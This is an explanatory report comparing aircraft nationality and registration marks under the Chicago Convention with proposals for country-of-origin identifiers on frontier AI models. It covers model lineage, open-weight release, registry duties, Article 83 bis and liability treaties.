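# Aircraft nationality marks as a model for country-of-origin identifiers on frontier AI models

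## What is the idea, and what does one need to know first?

Every aircraft that flies between countries carries a short code on its body. The code starts with a nationality mark, which shows the state where the aircraft is registered, such as SX for Greece, HA for Hungary or 8R for Guyana in the list kept by ICAO (2025), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The characters after it, called the registration mark, identify one aircraft on that state's register, which can be used to find the owner. In the United States, according to the FAA's *Aircraft Registration*, the Federal Aviation Administration needs an owner's name and address before it will register an aircraft, and anyone can download the whole database. The nationality mark is based on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, which gives the state of registration (the State of Registry) safety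 duties towards the aircraft.

The idea is to give AI models an equivalent identifier, attached to the model or to a record about it, that would lead a user, regulator or accident investigator to a responsible organisation and a country. The obvious candidates are frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computing used to train them.

An aircraft's nationality mark identifies the country where it is registered. A jet designed in France but registered in Guyana flies under the mark 8R, with nothing to indicate France. The mark can also change. Airlines now lease much of their fleets, and ICAO's *Aircraft nationality and registration* explains that a leased aircraft will probably have several nationalities during its working life. Most proposals for labelling AI models would instead identify the country where a developer made the model.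 Such an origin identifier is closer to a "made in" stamp than to a nationality mark.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a developed proposal to copy nationality marks for AI. The closest is Jasper's *“In-Flight Transponder” Code*, a short proposal on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It suggested that every model carry a unique ID in its code and broadcast its usage to a central server, much as an aircraft's transponder broadcasts its identity in flight. The scheme is for monitoring use and does not involve nationality. Serrao's *The Chicago Convention, AI, and State Responsibility*, a talk for civil aviation lawyers, discussed the treaty and AI together, but its subject was AI in aircraft systems and air traffic management. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews proposals to register AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little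 supervision. Those proposals are modelled on business registration and corporate law. There are also proposals for government registries of models, but their aim is to show governments what developers are building.

### Weights, training and access

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Developers don't write the weights by hand but set them through training. They run examples through the network, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A large model trains on billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, estimates that the first and biggest round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands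 of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A frontier model is physically a set of files. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up roughly 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Unlike an aircraft, a model can be duplicated by copying its files, and each copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power to run it has the model.

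Much therefore depends on whether the developer releases the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and customers send text and get text back only through the developer's app or programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, correct a fault for all customers at once, or cut a customer off. Some developers also let customers adapt a closed model through the same service, without handing over the weights.

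The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Users can host the model privately without sending data back to the developer, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as one of several benefits. But the developer cannot undo the release. If a website takes down its copy, that will stop casual users, but copies elsewhere will still work. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix, and people can remove safeguards much more easily than from a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies such a model for harmful purposes.

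Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A scheme that worked only for closed models would therefore miss models that are nearly as capable as those at the frontier.

### How one model becomes another

Developers make most models by adapting existing ones. The model they start from is the base model, and the result is a derivative model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and found large family trees of models connected in this way. There are four common ways to make a derivative model.

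Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. For example, a developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans. Fine-tuning either changes the base model's weights or, in a variant that takes less computation, leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that runs alongside them.

Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one, without retraining. In the simplest form, described in *M-Loss* (2026), the developer averages each weight, so a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3 in the merged model. A more refined method, task arithmetic, takes the changes that fine-tuning made to each weight, which *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes as deltas, and adds them to the common base model. Either way, the merged model has at least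 two parent models, which may come from different countries.

Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Going from the usual 16 bits per weight to 4 makes a model up to four times smaller, according to *QTALE* (2026). In a test on retrieving facts from patient records, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that this cut the memory needs of Llama 3.1 70B from 148.2 to 53.6 gigabytes and its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%. (Oddly, the milder 8-bit version did far worse, at 65.1%, so quantisation is not always harmless.)

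Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. No weights pass between them, so someone who has never had access to a closed model's files can still distil it by collecting its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

These steps are recorded only where somebody chose to write them down. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site's guide to the description file that goes with each model, explains how a publisher can name the base model and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised version of it. Distillation is not one of the listed options. Ordinary software often comes with a file that lists its components, but Cisco points out in a post on its own research that a model's dependencies are in the learned weights.

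### Three questions in one

Governments have started to care where AI models come from. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, are cheap and good, and in October 2026 they took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The Trump administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. China has a complaint too. Its commerce ministry believes that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese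 examples* (2026).

A disclosure rule would need a definition of a Chinese model, and that is harder than it sounds. Composer 2, the model behind the coding tool Cursor, comes from an American company, Anysphere, which built it on a version of Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Whether that makes Composer 2 American or Chinese depends on what the person asking wants to know. "Where is this model from?" runs together at least three questions:

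1. Who made it? This means the organisation that trained the model or released it under its own name, and the country where that organisation is based.
2. Who answers for it now? This means whoever runs the model, updates it and could switch it off, and whoever the law would hold to account if it did harm. These need not be the same party.
3. What did its makers build it from? This is a question about lineage, the chain of models from which the weights descend, and more loosely about training data and about any teacher models.

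In *Models don't have passports*, a study by Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain, including the organisations behind it, the descent of its weights, the sources of its data, and who keeps operational control. They argue that country labels use the publisher's home country as a stand-in for all six, which can lead to two kinds of error. A model from a company in an approved country can descend from weights that a rule was meant to keep out. A rule based on the label can also exclude an open-weight model that runs on a local machine, even though its foreign publisher has no access to it, receives no data from it and cannot update it. They accept that the publisher's country may be exactly the right test for some purposes, such as sanctions or industrial policy.

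The three questions already have different answers for some real models. Taiwan's government set out to develop a homegrown model, TAIDE, partly as an alternative to Chinese chatbots. Lawfare reports that its developers made it by training Meta's Llama further on Taiwanese government and media data, so the maker is Taiwanese and the lineage American. Airbnb uses Qwen, from China's Alibaba, for customer service, but says it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, so the maker and lineage are Chinese while the operation is American. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, also uses Qwen, but told Reuters, AsiaOne's source, that it had "substantially retrained" the model and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. One could fairly call Thomson Reuters the maker of the retrained version, though the lineage is still Chinese.

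Chang and colleagues end by saying that models "do not have passports; they have supply chains". This seems right as a criticism of origin labels, but it less clearly counts against a nationality mark. Aircraft have supply chains too, with engines from one country and wings from another, and the mark doesn't describe them. It answers the second question by identifying the state that has registered the aircraft and accepted duties towards it, whoever designed or built it. Copying the aircraft system faithfully would mean asking which state has accepted responsibility for a model, and at present there may be no such state.

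### A model in four countries

An invented case helps to keep the questions apart. A laboratory in country A trains a frontier model and publishes the weights. A software company in country B downloads them, fine-tunes the model on insurance claims and publishes the result under its own brand. A cloud company in country C, the host, runs this version on its computers for paying customers. One customer, an insurer in country D, is the deployer and uses the model to sort claims from the public. The insurer rejects a valid claim because the model misread it.

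The first question has two reasonable answers, since the laboratory in A did nearly all the training and the company in B produced the version that made the mistake. The lineage is simple if the documentation is accurate and complete, because the company in B fine-tuned the model from A. It would be less simple if the laboratory in A had distilled part of its model from a competitor's model in another country without disclosing it.

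The hard part is deciding who answers for the model now. The laboratory in A cannot recall its weights and may never have heard of the insurer. The company in B may have introduced the fault, but it does not run the model. The host in C could switch the model off immediately, but only on its own machines, and it may know very little about how the model was trained. The insurer in D decided to use the model on claims and can stop using it, but it may never have held a copy of the weights.

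The Chicago Convention does not recognise dual registration, where one aircraft is registered in two states at once, so a strict copy of the aircraft rule would require one of these four countries to be the model's state of registration. Regulators would also have to decide what to register. An aircraft register has one entry for each physical machine, but an entry for a model could refer to the model that A published, the version that B made from it, or the copy running in C. A host in a fifth country can also download B's version and start serving it without telling any of the others.

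## How does an aircraft get its mark, and what does the mark show?

An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. This idea comes from shipping, where, according to ICAO, a national flag shows a ship's country of registration.

### From Paris to Chicago

Governments discussed the nationality of aircraft at a conference in Paris in 1910 but did not sign an agreement. They reached one there in 1919. The U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919), which printed the text a month before the treaty's date of 13 October, already contains most of the modern rule. An aircraft took the nationality of the state that had it on its register, could not validly be on two registers, and had to carry nationality and registration marks on international flights. Nationality was also a condition of entry to foreign airspace, because states agreed to admit only aircraft with the nationality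 of a member state, except by special and temporary permission.

The 1919 rules, unlike today's, tied nationality to ownership. A state could register an aircraft only if the aircraft belonged wholly to that state's nationals. A company could be the registered owner only if the company, its chairman and at least two-thirds of its directors all had that state's nationality. The aircraft had to display the owner's name and residence next to the marks, and every month the member states sent each other copies of new registrations and cancellations. So in 1919 a French mark would have been good evidence of a French owner.

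That link did not last. The amended *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919) records that in 1929 the commission overseeing the treaty approved changes to several articles, including the one on ownership. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which came into force in 1947, has no ownership test.

The Chicago Convention leaves the practical details to annexes, which ICAO's governing Council adopts and amends. Annex 7 covers marks. According to ICAO's *Annex 7* (2012), the Council adopted the first version on 8 February 1949, and it took effect on 1 July that year. It is the shortest annex, and most of its amendments have been small. One, listed in the summary *Annex 7 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, specified that hovercraft are not aircraft. The sixth edition, with its seventh amendment, was still current in May 2026, when Airservices Australia's *Differences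 from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) took effect.

### What the treaty requires

The Chicago Convention (formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944) sets out the rules on nationality in five short articles. Under Article 17, "Aircraft have the nationality of the State in which they are registered." Nothing else about the aircraft affects its nationality.

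Under Article 18, an aircraft cannot be "validly registered" in more than one state, though its owner may move it from one register to another. The word "validly" matters. Nothing physically prevents a second state from adding an aircraft to its register, but the entry has no standing under the treaty. (ICAO's Council called on Russia in 2022 to stop breaking the Convention in this area, as AviTrader reported.)

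Article 19 leaves the conditions for registration to each state's law. The treaty sets no minimum connection between the owner and the state, so practice varies. The FAA's *Part 4* (2022) is a template, based partly on American law, that governments can adapt. It would let a state register aircraft owned by its citizens, permanent residents or government bodies. A company would qualify if it was lawfully organised in the state and the aircraft was based and mainly used there. A state could drop the condition on where the aircraft is based and used and still comply with Article 19. One aircraft may then qualify for several registers, and its owner can choose between them.

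Article 20 requires every aircraft "engaged in international air navigation" to bear its nationality and registration marks. It does not cover purely domestic flights, but the FAA's template applies the same requirement to every civil aircraft on the state's register.

Article 21 requires each state to give any other member state, or ICAO, information on request about the registration and ownership of a particular aircraft on its register. States must also report to ICAO what they can about the ownership and control of aircraft that habitually fly abroad, and ICAO shares this with other members on request. This is looser than the monthly exchange of 1919. It also gives the public no right to the information, so a journalist or an accident victim who wants to know who owns an aircraft depends on how open the particular register is.

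Article 29 requires aircraft on international flights to carry certain documents, including a certificate of registration. Article 16 lets the authorities of any member state inspect those documents on landing or departure, so an official can compare the certificate with the mark painted on the aircraft without contacting anyone abroad.

Article 3 excludes state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service, from the Convention. The exclusion depends on how an aircraft is used, so the Convention could apply to only one of a government's two identical transport planes. The Convention does not require state aircraft to carry marks, but they need special authorisation to fly over or land in another country.

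### From radio call sign to painted mark

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, allots each country a series of radio call signs, and under Annex 7 the country picks its nationality mark from the opening characters of that series. Ireland got EI and EJ this way, and Kenya got 5Y. The country then reports its choice to ICAO, which publishes the full list every June and December.

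ICAO's *Aircraft Nationality Marks, National Emblems and Common Marks* lists four marks that depart from the call-sign rule, including RP for the Philippines and RDPL for Laos. Switzerland and Liechtenstein share the letters HB and distinguish their aircraft by adding their national emblems. China's B also covers Hong Kong and Macao, while the United Kingdom uses G and has separate marks for its territories, such as VP-B and VQ-B for Bermuda. Andorra, Kiribati, Timor-Leste and Tuvalu are parties to the Convention but have not notified ICAO of any mark.

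The State of Registry then assigns the registration mark, which can be letters, numbers or both, with a hyphen in front if it starts with a letter. The mark must avoid combinations that could be mistaken for a distress call, such as SOS or PAN, or for the three-letter radio codes that begin with Q. Kenya never reassigns a mark to a different aircraft, according to the Kenya Civil Aviation Authority's *Registration, Re-registration and De-registration of Aircraft* (2026). That makes a mark in an old document easier to trace.

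Annex 7 specifies how the marks must be displayed, and the FAA's template reproduces its measurements. On an ordinary aeroplane, the marks go under the left wing, at least 50 centimetres high, and on both sides of the fuselage or on the tail fin, at least 30 centimetres high. The characters are plain capitals and Arabic numerals, two-thirds as wide as they are tall (apart from 1 and I), in a colour that contrasts with the background. Ornament is not allowed, nor is any nearby design that might confuse the reader. The operator can use something other than paint if it is about as permanent, and must keep the marks clean and visible.

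Paint burns, so every aircraft must also have an identification plate made of metal or other fireproof material, in a prominent position near the main entrance. The plate repeats the nationality and registration marks. The FAA's template adds the aircraft's type, its model and the serial number its manufacturer gave it.

### The register and the certificate

The certificate of registration is a one-page form. The version that states have used for years shows the marks, the manufacturer and its name for the aircraft type, the serial number, and the owner's name and address. The register holds the same information and anything else the national authority wants to record.

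Annex 7's seventh amendment changes the registration certificate, and the FAA's template gives 26 November 2026 as the date of the switch. The new form names the certificate's holder and has boxes to show whether the holder registered the aircraft as owner, as operator or on some other basis. If the holder is not the owner, a separate field gives the owner's details. The old form had space only for the owner, which did not suit states that register aircraft in the operator's name.

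Some states record much more. *Civil aircraft register* (2026), the form that Jordan's Civil Aviation Regulatory Commission (CARC) uses for its entries, has separate fields for the country of manufacture, the owner's nationality and the operator's nationality. These fields suggest that Jordan's nationality mark, JY, does not already provide this information.

The register also does not prove who owns an aircraft. Under CARC's *Part 47*, the commission issues the certificate to the person who appears from the submitted documents to be the owner, but does not certify that this person is the owner. An investigator who finds a name on a register like this can question that person, but needs other evidence to establish ownership.

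### A mark without a country

The one exception to national marks concerns aircraft run by international agencies. At the Chicago conference, Australia and New Zealand proposed an international authority that would own and operate the aircraft on the world's main routes. Brazil replied that ownership had to remain national, the United States agreed, and the conference rejected the plan. But it kept part of the idea in Article 77, which allows states to set up joint airlines and "international operating agencies". The article left ICAO's Council to decide how the rules on nationality would apply to aircraft run by these agencies.

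The Council did not do so until 1967. *The Problem of Registration and Nationality of Aircraft*, a 1970 master's thesis by Goreish, describes how multinational airlines such as Scandinavian Airlines System and Air Afrique managed with national registration. The Council's resolution offered an alternative, registration "on other than a national basis", which Goreish considered a radical break with about sixty years of practice. An amendment to Annex 7 then created the common mark, which ICAO assigns to an agency from ICAO's own block of call signs, 4YA to 4YZ.

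Few operators have used a common mark, and ICAO's June 2025 list has only one, 4YB, for Arab Air Cargo, which Jordan and Iraq established together. The list names Jordan as the state that performs the functions of State of Registry. The break with tradition was therefore smaller in practice than Goreish's description suggests, because one country still has to perform those functions even when the mark belongs to no country.

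### One airliner, three marks

In a hypothetical case, Boeing builds a 737 in the United States and sells it to a leasing company in Dublin, which puts it on the Irish register as EI-QZZ. No real aircraft should have this mark, because of the rule about Q. The leasing company then rents the aircraft to an airline in Portugal.

Suppose an inspector at an airport in Morocco wants to know who owns a Boeing aircraft with the letters EI on its fuselage. ICAO's list assigns those letters to Ireland. The certificate on board gives the aircraft's full mark, manufacturer, type and serial number, and the name and address of its owner, a leasing company. To check that the certificate is genuine, the Moroccan authorities can ask Ireland under Article 21 of the Chicago Convention, and Ireland has to answer from its register.

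From the mark alone, the inspector could identify only a state and find one entry on its register. The mark did not show that Boeing made the aircraft in the United States, and it did not identify the Portuguese airline. The airline's name is probably on the fuselage in much larger letters, but that is advertising and has no connection with the register. The mark also did not show the owner's nationality. The company in Dublin might be a subsidiary of a foreign bank, and even the certificate would list only the subsidiary.

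When the lease ends, the company sells the aircraft to an airline in Kenya. A sale within Ireland could have left the mark alone and required only a new certificate. A move to the Kenyan register takes longer:

1. The Irish authority removes the aircraft from its register and issues a certificate of deregistration. Annex 7 has had a standard form for this since its seventh amendment, which, according to EU Monitor, was meant to make transfers between states easier.
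2. The seller takes off the Irish marks. The FAA's template requires this before delivery to a buyer who could not register the aircraft in the same state.
3. The Kenyan authority checks the buyer's documents, including maintenance records that go back to the aircraft's manufacture, and inspects the aircraft itself.
4. Ireland confirms the deregistration directly to Kenya. KCAA will not accept this confirmation from the applicant, presumably because an applicant could forge it.
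5. Kenya assigns a mark beginning with 5Y, issues its own certificate and makes an entry on its register.
6. The new owner obtains a Kenyan certificate of airworthiness. The Irish one does not simply carry over, since the two countries may have different requirements.

Kenya also assigns a new 24-bit address, a code that identifies the aircraft electronically and indicates its State of Registry, so the electronic identity changes along with the painted one. If the aircraft is the first of its type on the Kenyan register, Kenya also notifies the State of Design, which for a Boeing 737 is the United States.

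For a time between the first step and the fifth, the aircraft is on neither register, because Ireland has to remove it before Kenya can validly add it. KCAA expects some gap in most transfers, perhaps only minutes or hours, because of time zones or final paperwork. If the gap continues, no state is responsible for the aircraft under the Chicago Convention, and it becomes steadily harder to establish whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

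Some years later the Kenyan airline sells the aircraft to a company that wants it on Bermuda's register. Kenya is now the exporting state, so KCAA asks for the original certificates back, proof that the airline has paid its landing and navigation charges, and evidence that the marks, the plate and the 24-bit address have been removed. If the airline borrowed money against the aircraft, it may have given the lender an irrevocable authorisation to deregister and export it under the Cape Town Convention, a treaty on aircraft finance. If KCAA has recorded this authorisation, only the lender or its representative can request deregistration, so the airline cannot move the aircraft to a foreign register without the lender's agreement.

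Bermuda then issues a mark beginning with VP-B or VQ-B. The aircraft has now had marks from three registers, and the latest mark does not indicate any link to Kenya, Ireland or the United States. The manufacturer's serial number has stayed the same. It appears on each certificate of registration and deregistration, so each new authority can check that it is registering the aircraft the last one released.

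If anything on the aircraft works as an origin identifier, it is this serial number, which leads back to Boeing.

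## What must the state of registration do, and who pays for damage?

If an aircraft crashes into a house, the compensation treaties make the airline or other operator pay for the damage. No article of the Chicago Convention makes the State of Registry, whose mark the aircraft carries, compensate anyone. That state must supervise the aircraft, and it can apply its criminal law to what people do on board. Registration therefore matters a great deal for supervision and criminal jurisdiction, but only indirectly for liability. All three are called "responsibility", which is probably why people assume the State of Registry must pay.

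(A state could still end up paying by other routes. If it neglects its treaty duties, it may owe something to other states under general international law, and some countries' courts may hear a claim that a regulator certified an aircraft carelessly. But then it would be paying for its own failure, and not because its mark was on the tail.)

### What the state has to supervise

Article 12 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* covers the rules of the air, such as which aircraft gives way. Each state undertakes to make aircraft in its airspace follow its rules, and to make aircraft carrying its nationality mark follow the local rules "wherever such aircraft may be". If the pilot of a Kenyan aircraft breaks French rules over France, both France and Kenya have a duty to ensure the pilot is prosecuted. Over the high seas, where no state has its own rules, the rules made under the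 Convention apply.

Article 31 requires every aircraft on international flights to have a certificate of airworthiness "issued or rendered valid" by the State of Registry. The state can therefore accept another country's certificate instead of issuing its own, which must help small registries with few engineers. Article 32 applies the same rule to the licences of pilots and other operating crew. For example, a pilot with a Brazilian licence can't fly an Irish aircraft abroad until Ireland validates the licence, even if the airline is Brazilian.

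In return, Article 33 requires other member states to recognise these certificates and licences, provided the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline might need a separate certificate from every country on its route. A state may still refuse to let its own nationals fly over its territory on a foreign pilot's licence.

A state that cannot meet an ICAO standard may depart from it by notifying ICAO under Article 38, but Article 33 obliges other states to recognise its certificates only if they were issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the failings, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. An aircraft therefore needs adequate certificates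 as well as a nationality mark to enter foreign airspace on equal terms.

### How other states check

Besides inspecting documents, an official at a foreign airport can search the aircraft under Article 16, as long as this causes no unreasonable delay. In a study of how the opening of airline markets affected safety, ICAO (2005) pointed out that an aircraft with a valid certificate of airworthiness is not necessarily airworthy. If a part fails, the operating rules forbid the airline to fly the aircraft until someone has fixed it, but the State of Registry does not normally suspend the certificate, so an inspector who looked only at the paperwork would find nothing wrong.

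If the inspector finds damage, the local authority can detain the aircraft, but it must tell the State of Registry at once and pass on the information that state needs to judge whether the aircraft is airworthy. The State of Registry still makes that judgement. Under an amendment that applied from December 2007, it must at least consider any limits the detaining state proposes before it lets the aircraft fly elsewhere for repair.

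ICAO audits whether a state has the laws, staff and procedures to do its job, not whether a particular aircraft is safe. Between March 1999 and July 2004, its auditors visited 181 states and found that considerable numbers fell short on crew licensing, flight operations or airworthiness. On follow-up visits, they found that many of the significant deficiencies remained. These findings are too old to show how states perform today, but they do show that many governments had accepted duties they were not carrying out.

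ICAO has no power to remove an aircraft from a national register. Its Council can report a breach to the member states and, if the offending state does nothing within a reasonable time, to the Assembly, where all members sit. In a formal dispute between states, members must close their airspace to an airline that the Council finds is defying a final decision, and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default.

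Bans by other governments have a greater effect. Under Article 6, scheduled international flights need permission from the country they enter, so any state can refuse an airline it considers unsafe. The European Union does this collectively. According to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), the June 2026 update was the 48th since the list began in 2006. It took every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan off the list, because the country's oversight had improved over 20 years, and added one Algerian carrier.

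The update left 154 airlines under a ban. As the European Commission explains, 126 of them hold certificates from 16 countries with inadequate safety oversight. A well-run airline can therefore lose access to Europe because its regulator is weak, which gives it a reason to lobby its own government for a better one. There is commercial pressure too, since only 8% of Europeans say they would go ahead and book with an airline on the list. (Only half of them know that the list exists.)

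But the EU sorts these airlines by the country that certified them, not by the marks on their aircraft. If a banned airline leases a jet on the Irish register, the Irish mark does not exempt the flight from the ban. The system's strongest sanction therefore works mainly through the certifying state, which the mark does not identify.

### Four states behind one aircraft

The 1944 Convention gave nearly all the safety duties to the State of Registry. ICAO's annexes have since divided the work among four roles. One country may fill all four, but the roles are often split between countries, as with the Boeing 737 that a Dublin company owns and leases to a Portuguese airline.

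| Role | Which state it is | Main safety work | For the leased 737 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Registry | The state whose register lists the aircraft | Certifies that the individual aircraft is airworthy; issues or validates crew licences | Ireland |
| State of the Operator | The state where the operator has its principal place of business | Certifies the airline and supervises its flights, training and procedures | Portugal |
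| State of Design | The state with authority over the organisation responsible for the design | Approves the type; tells registries about faults and required corrections | United States |
| State of Manufacture | The state with authority over the organisation that carries out final assembly | Makes sure that each aircraft leaves the factory as designed | United States |

Portugal gives the airline an air operator certificate, which covers the company, while Ireland's certificate of airworthiness covers a single aircraft. ICAO's 2005 study found that this arrangement could, in practice, divide responsibility among several states. An airline with aircraft from several registers has to deal with several airworthiness authorities. Some applicants for an operator certificate were little more than a corporate skeleton, with foreign companies supplying the aircraft, the crews and most of the work.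 The study described "a cascade of States", each with a share of the responsibility.

If the leased 737 ran off a runway in Morocco and several passengers were badly hurt, Article 26 of the Convention would require Morocco to hold an inquiry, let Ireland appoint observers, and send Ireland the report. Article 26 mentions no other state, but Annex 13, ICAO's annex on accident investigation, also lets the States of the Operator, Design and Manufacture send representatives. This makes sense because Ireland may know little beyond what is in its own files, while Portugal has supervised the airline's training and the Americans know how the brakes are supposed to work.

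If the aircraft had come down on the high seas instead, Ireland would normally lead the investigation, since the accident would have happened in no state's territory. Registering an aircraft therefore brings a real burden. But the investigation would not decide who should pay, because under Annex 13 its only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

### Moving the duties to the operator's state

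A leased aircraft may spend years abroad without returning to the country where it is registered. If an aircraft registered in Ireland is based in Portugal, for example, Irish inspectors must supervise an aircraft they rarely see, while Portuguese inspectors, who could examine it any day, have no authority over its airworthiness. The problem is worst under a flag of convenience, where the owner chose the register for its light rules.

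Article 83 bis is the treaty's remedy. It lets the State of Registry hand some or all of four duties to the State of the Operator, by agreement between the two governments:

- enforcing the rules of the air (Article 12);
- licensing the aircraft's radio and the people who use it (Article 30);
- certifying airworthiness (Article 31);
- licensing the crew (Article 32(a)).

The State of Registry is then no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred. The transfer binds other countries only once the two governments have registered the agreement with ICAO and ICAO has published it, or once one of the two has told them directly. The aircraft stays on the same register and keeps the same mark. Under such an agreement, an inspector who reads the Irish mark EI on the fuselage may need to write to Lisbon rather than Dublin about the pilot's licence.

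ICAO's Assembly approved Article 83 bis in 1980, but it did not come into force until June 1997. ICAO's list of ratifications, *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, shows 181 parties, compared with 193 for the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*. The remaining dozen or so states have not agreed to recognise these transfers. In letters included in ICAO's *Article 83 bis Repository*, some of them explain how they treat the aircraft concerned.

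Fewer states used Article 83 bis than ratified it. In March 2005, 114 agreements were in force, involving only 34 states. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2013) counted 147 registered agreements among 51 states, with about 80 more waiting for registration. Even these figures overstate the article's use. Auditors who read the agreements found that most did not transfer any of the duties it covers, and only set out surveillance work that already belonged to the State of the Operator. The agreements that did transfer duties mainly covered crew licensing. Fewer than a handful transferred responsibility for airworthiness, the duty that is hardest to perform from a distance.

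ICAO's Council blamed the difficulty of negotiating between pairs of governments, not the legal text. The 2013 paper describes some of the obstacles. Some constitutions require a minister or the whole cabinet to sign, even though ICAO's guidance treats these agreements as routine arrangements between aviation authorities. A lease of a few weeks may end before the formalities are complete. Of the states that had ratified the article, 68% had not changed their own laws and procedures to allow for a transfer, so a regulator could agree to take over a duty that it had no power at home to perform. ICAO suggested umbrella agreements, under which ministers sign once and officials then add individual aircraft.

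ICAO also worked on the simpler problem of identifying which states are involved. Since November 2008, aircraft on international flights have had to carry a certified copy of their operator's certificate so that inspectors can identify the State of the Operator. In November 2011, ICAO put a database of aircraft registrations, owners and operators online, but by 2013 only 44 states were supplying data.

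Bermuda, which runs one of the largest offshore registers, is probably the best-known user of Article 83 bis. Its agreement with Russia lasted from 2001 to 2022. In a brochure meant to attract more such business, the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority says it oversaw more than 700 commercial aircraft under the agreement. Russia took over some of the duties but not airworthiness. Ireland had a similar agreement that also didn't transfer airworthiness duties, according to *On Reports of Potential Reregistration of Aircraft*, a 2022 McGill University commentary by the air lawyers Wedenig and Hanley.

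That gap became important after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ireland, and reportedly Bermuda, could no longer make sure that the leased aircraft in Russia were airworthy, so they began to revoke their airworthiness certificates. An aircraft cannot lawfully fly abroad without a certificate from its State of Registry. A registry that cannot check an aircraft is supposed to stop certifying it, even when that costs the owner, who is the registry's customer, a great deal of money. The revocations are good evidence that this duty affects what registries do, at least those that take it seriously.

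### Whose law applies on board

An airliner can cross several countries on one flight, so if one passenger assaults another, it may be hard to establish which country the aircraft was over, and that country may have no interest in the matter. The *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (1963), known as the Tokyo Convention, gives the State of Registry jurisdiction regardless of which country the aircraft was over. It covers crimes, as well as acts that endanger the aircraft or good order on board, whether or not those acts are crimes. Each member state must ensure that its law covers offences on the aircraft it has registered.

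Wedenig and Hanley describe this as "quasi-territorial" jurisdiction and note that an aircraft keeps its nationality even on the ground abroad. The Soviet Union relied on this in 1979 to keep American authorities off a Soviet aircraft after the dancer Alexander Godunov defected in the United States. Wedenig and Hanley think that without the nationality rule, events on board would presumably fall under the law of whatever country the aircraft was flying over.

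Leasing also complicates criminal jurisdiction. If a drunk passenger hits a steward on the leased 737 and the aircraft lands in Morocco, the Tokyo Convention gives jurisdiction to Ireland, where the aircraft is registered. The passenger, the steward and the airline may have no connection with Ireland, and an Irish prosecutor may see little reason to take the case. A 2014 protocol therefore extends jurisdiction to the state where the aircraft lands and the State of the Operator, as ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026) explains.

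The Tokyo Convention had 187 parties on ICAO's 2019 list, but far fewer states have joined the protocol. The protocol had 58 parties in February 2026, according to ICAO's *Status of Certain States with Regard to Selected International Air Law Instruments* (2026), and ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026) records five more by July. Registration is therefore still the main link between an offence and a court for many flights. However, Ireland's right to prosecute the passenger does not oblige it to compensate the steward.

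### Who pays for damage

The Montreal Convention, formally the *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (1999), is the main treaty for passengers and cargo. It covers all international carriage of people, baggage and cargo by aircraft for payment. The carrier is liable if a passenger dies or is injured in an accident on board, and for claims up to a set amount, it cannot avoid liability by proving that it took care. The state of registration has no part in this, and neither the treaty's scope nor the carrier's liability depends on the aircraft's nationality mark.

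A passenger usually doesn't need the register to find a defendant, because the airline's name is on the ticket. Finding the defendant is harder with code-sharing, where one airline sells the seat and another flies the aircraft. LegaCarta's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air*, a summary of the Montreal Convention in a database of trade treaties, says the treaty's improvements include a clearer statement of these airlines' obligations and, on certain conditions, a right for a passenger or the passenger's family to sue in the passenger's home country. The convention had 143 parties in February 2026, and Turkmenistan and Grenada joined by June.

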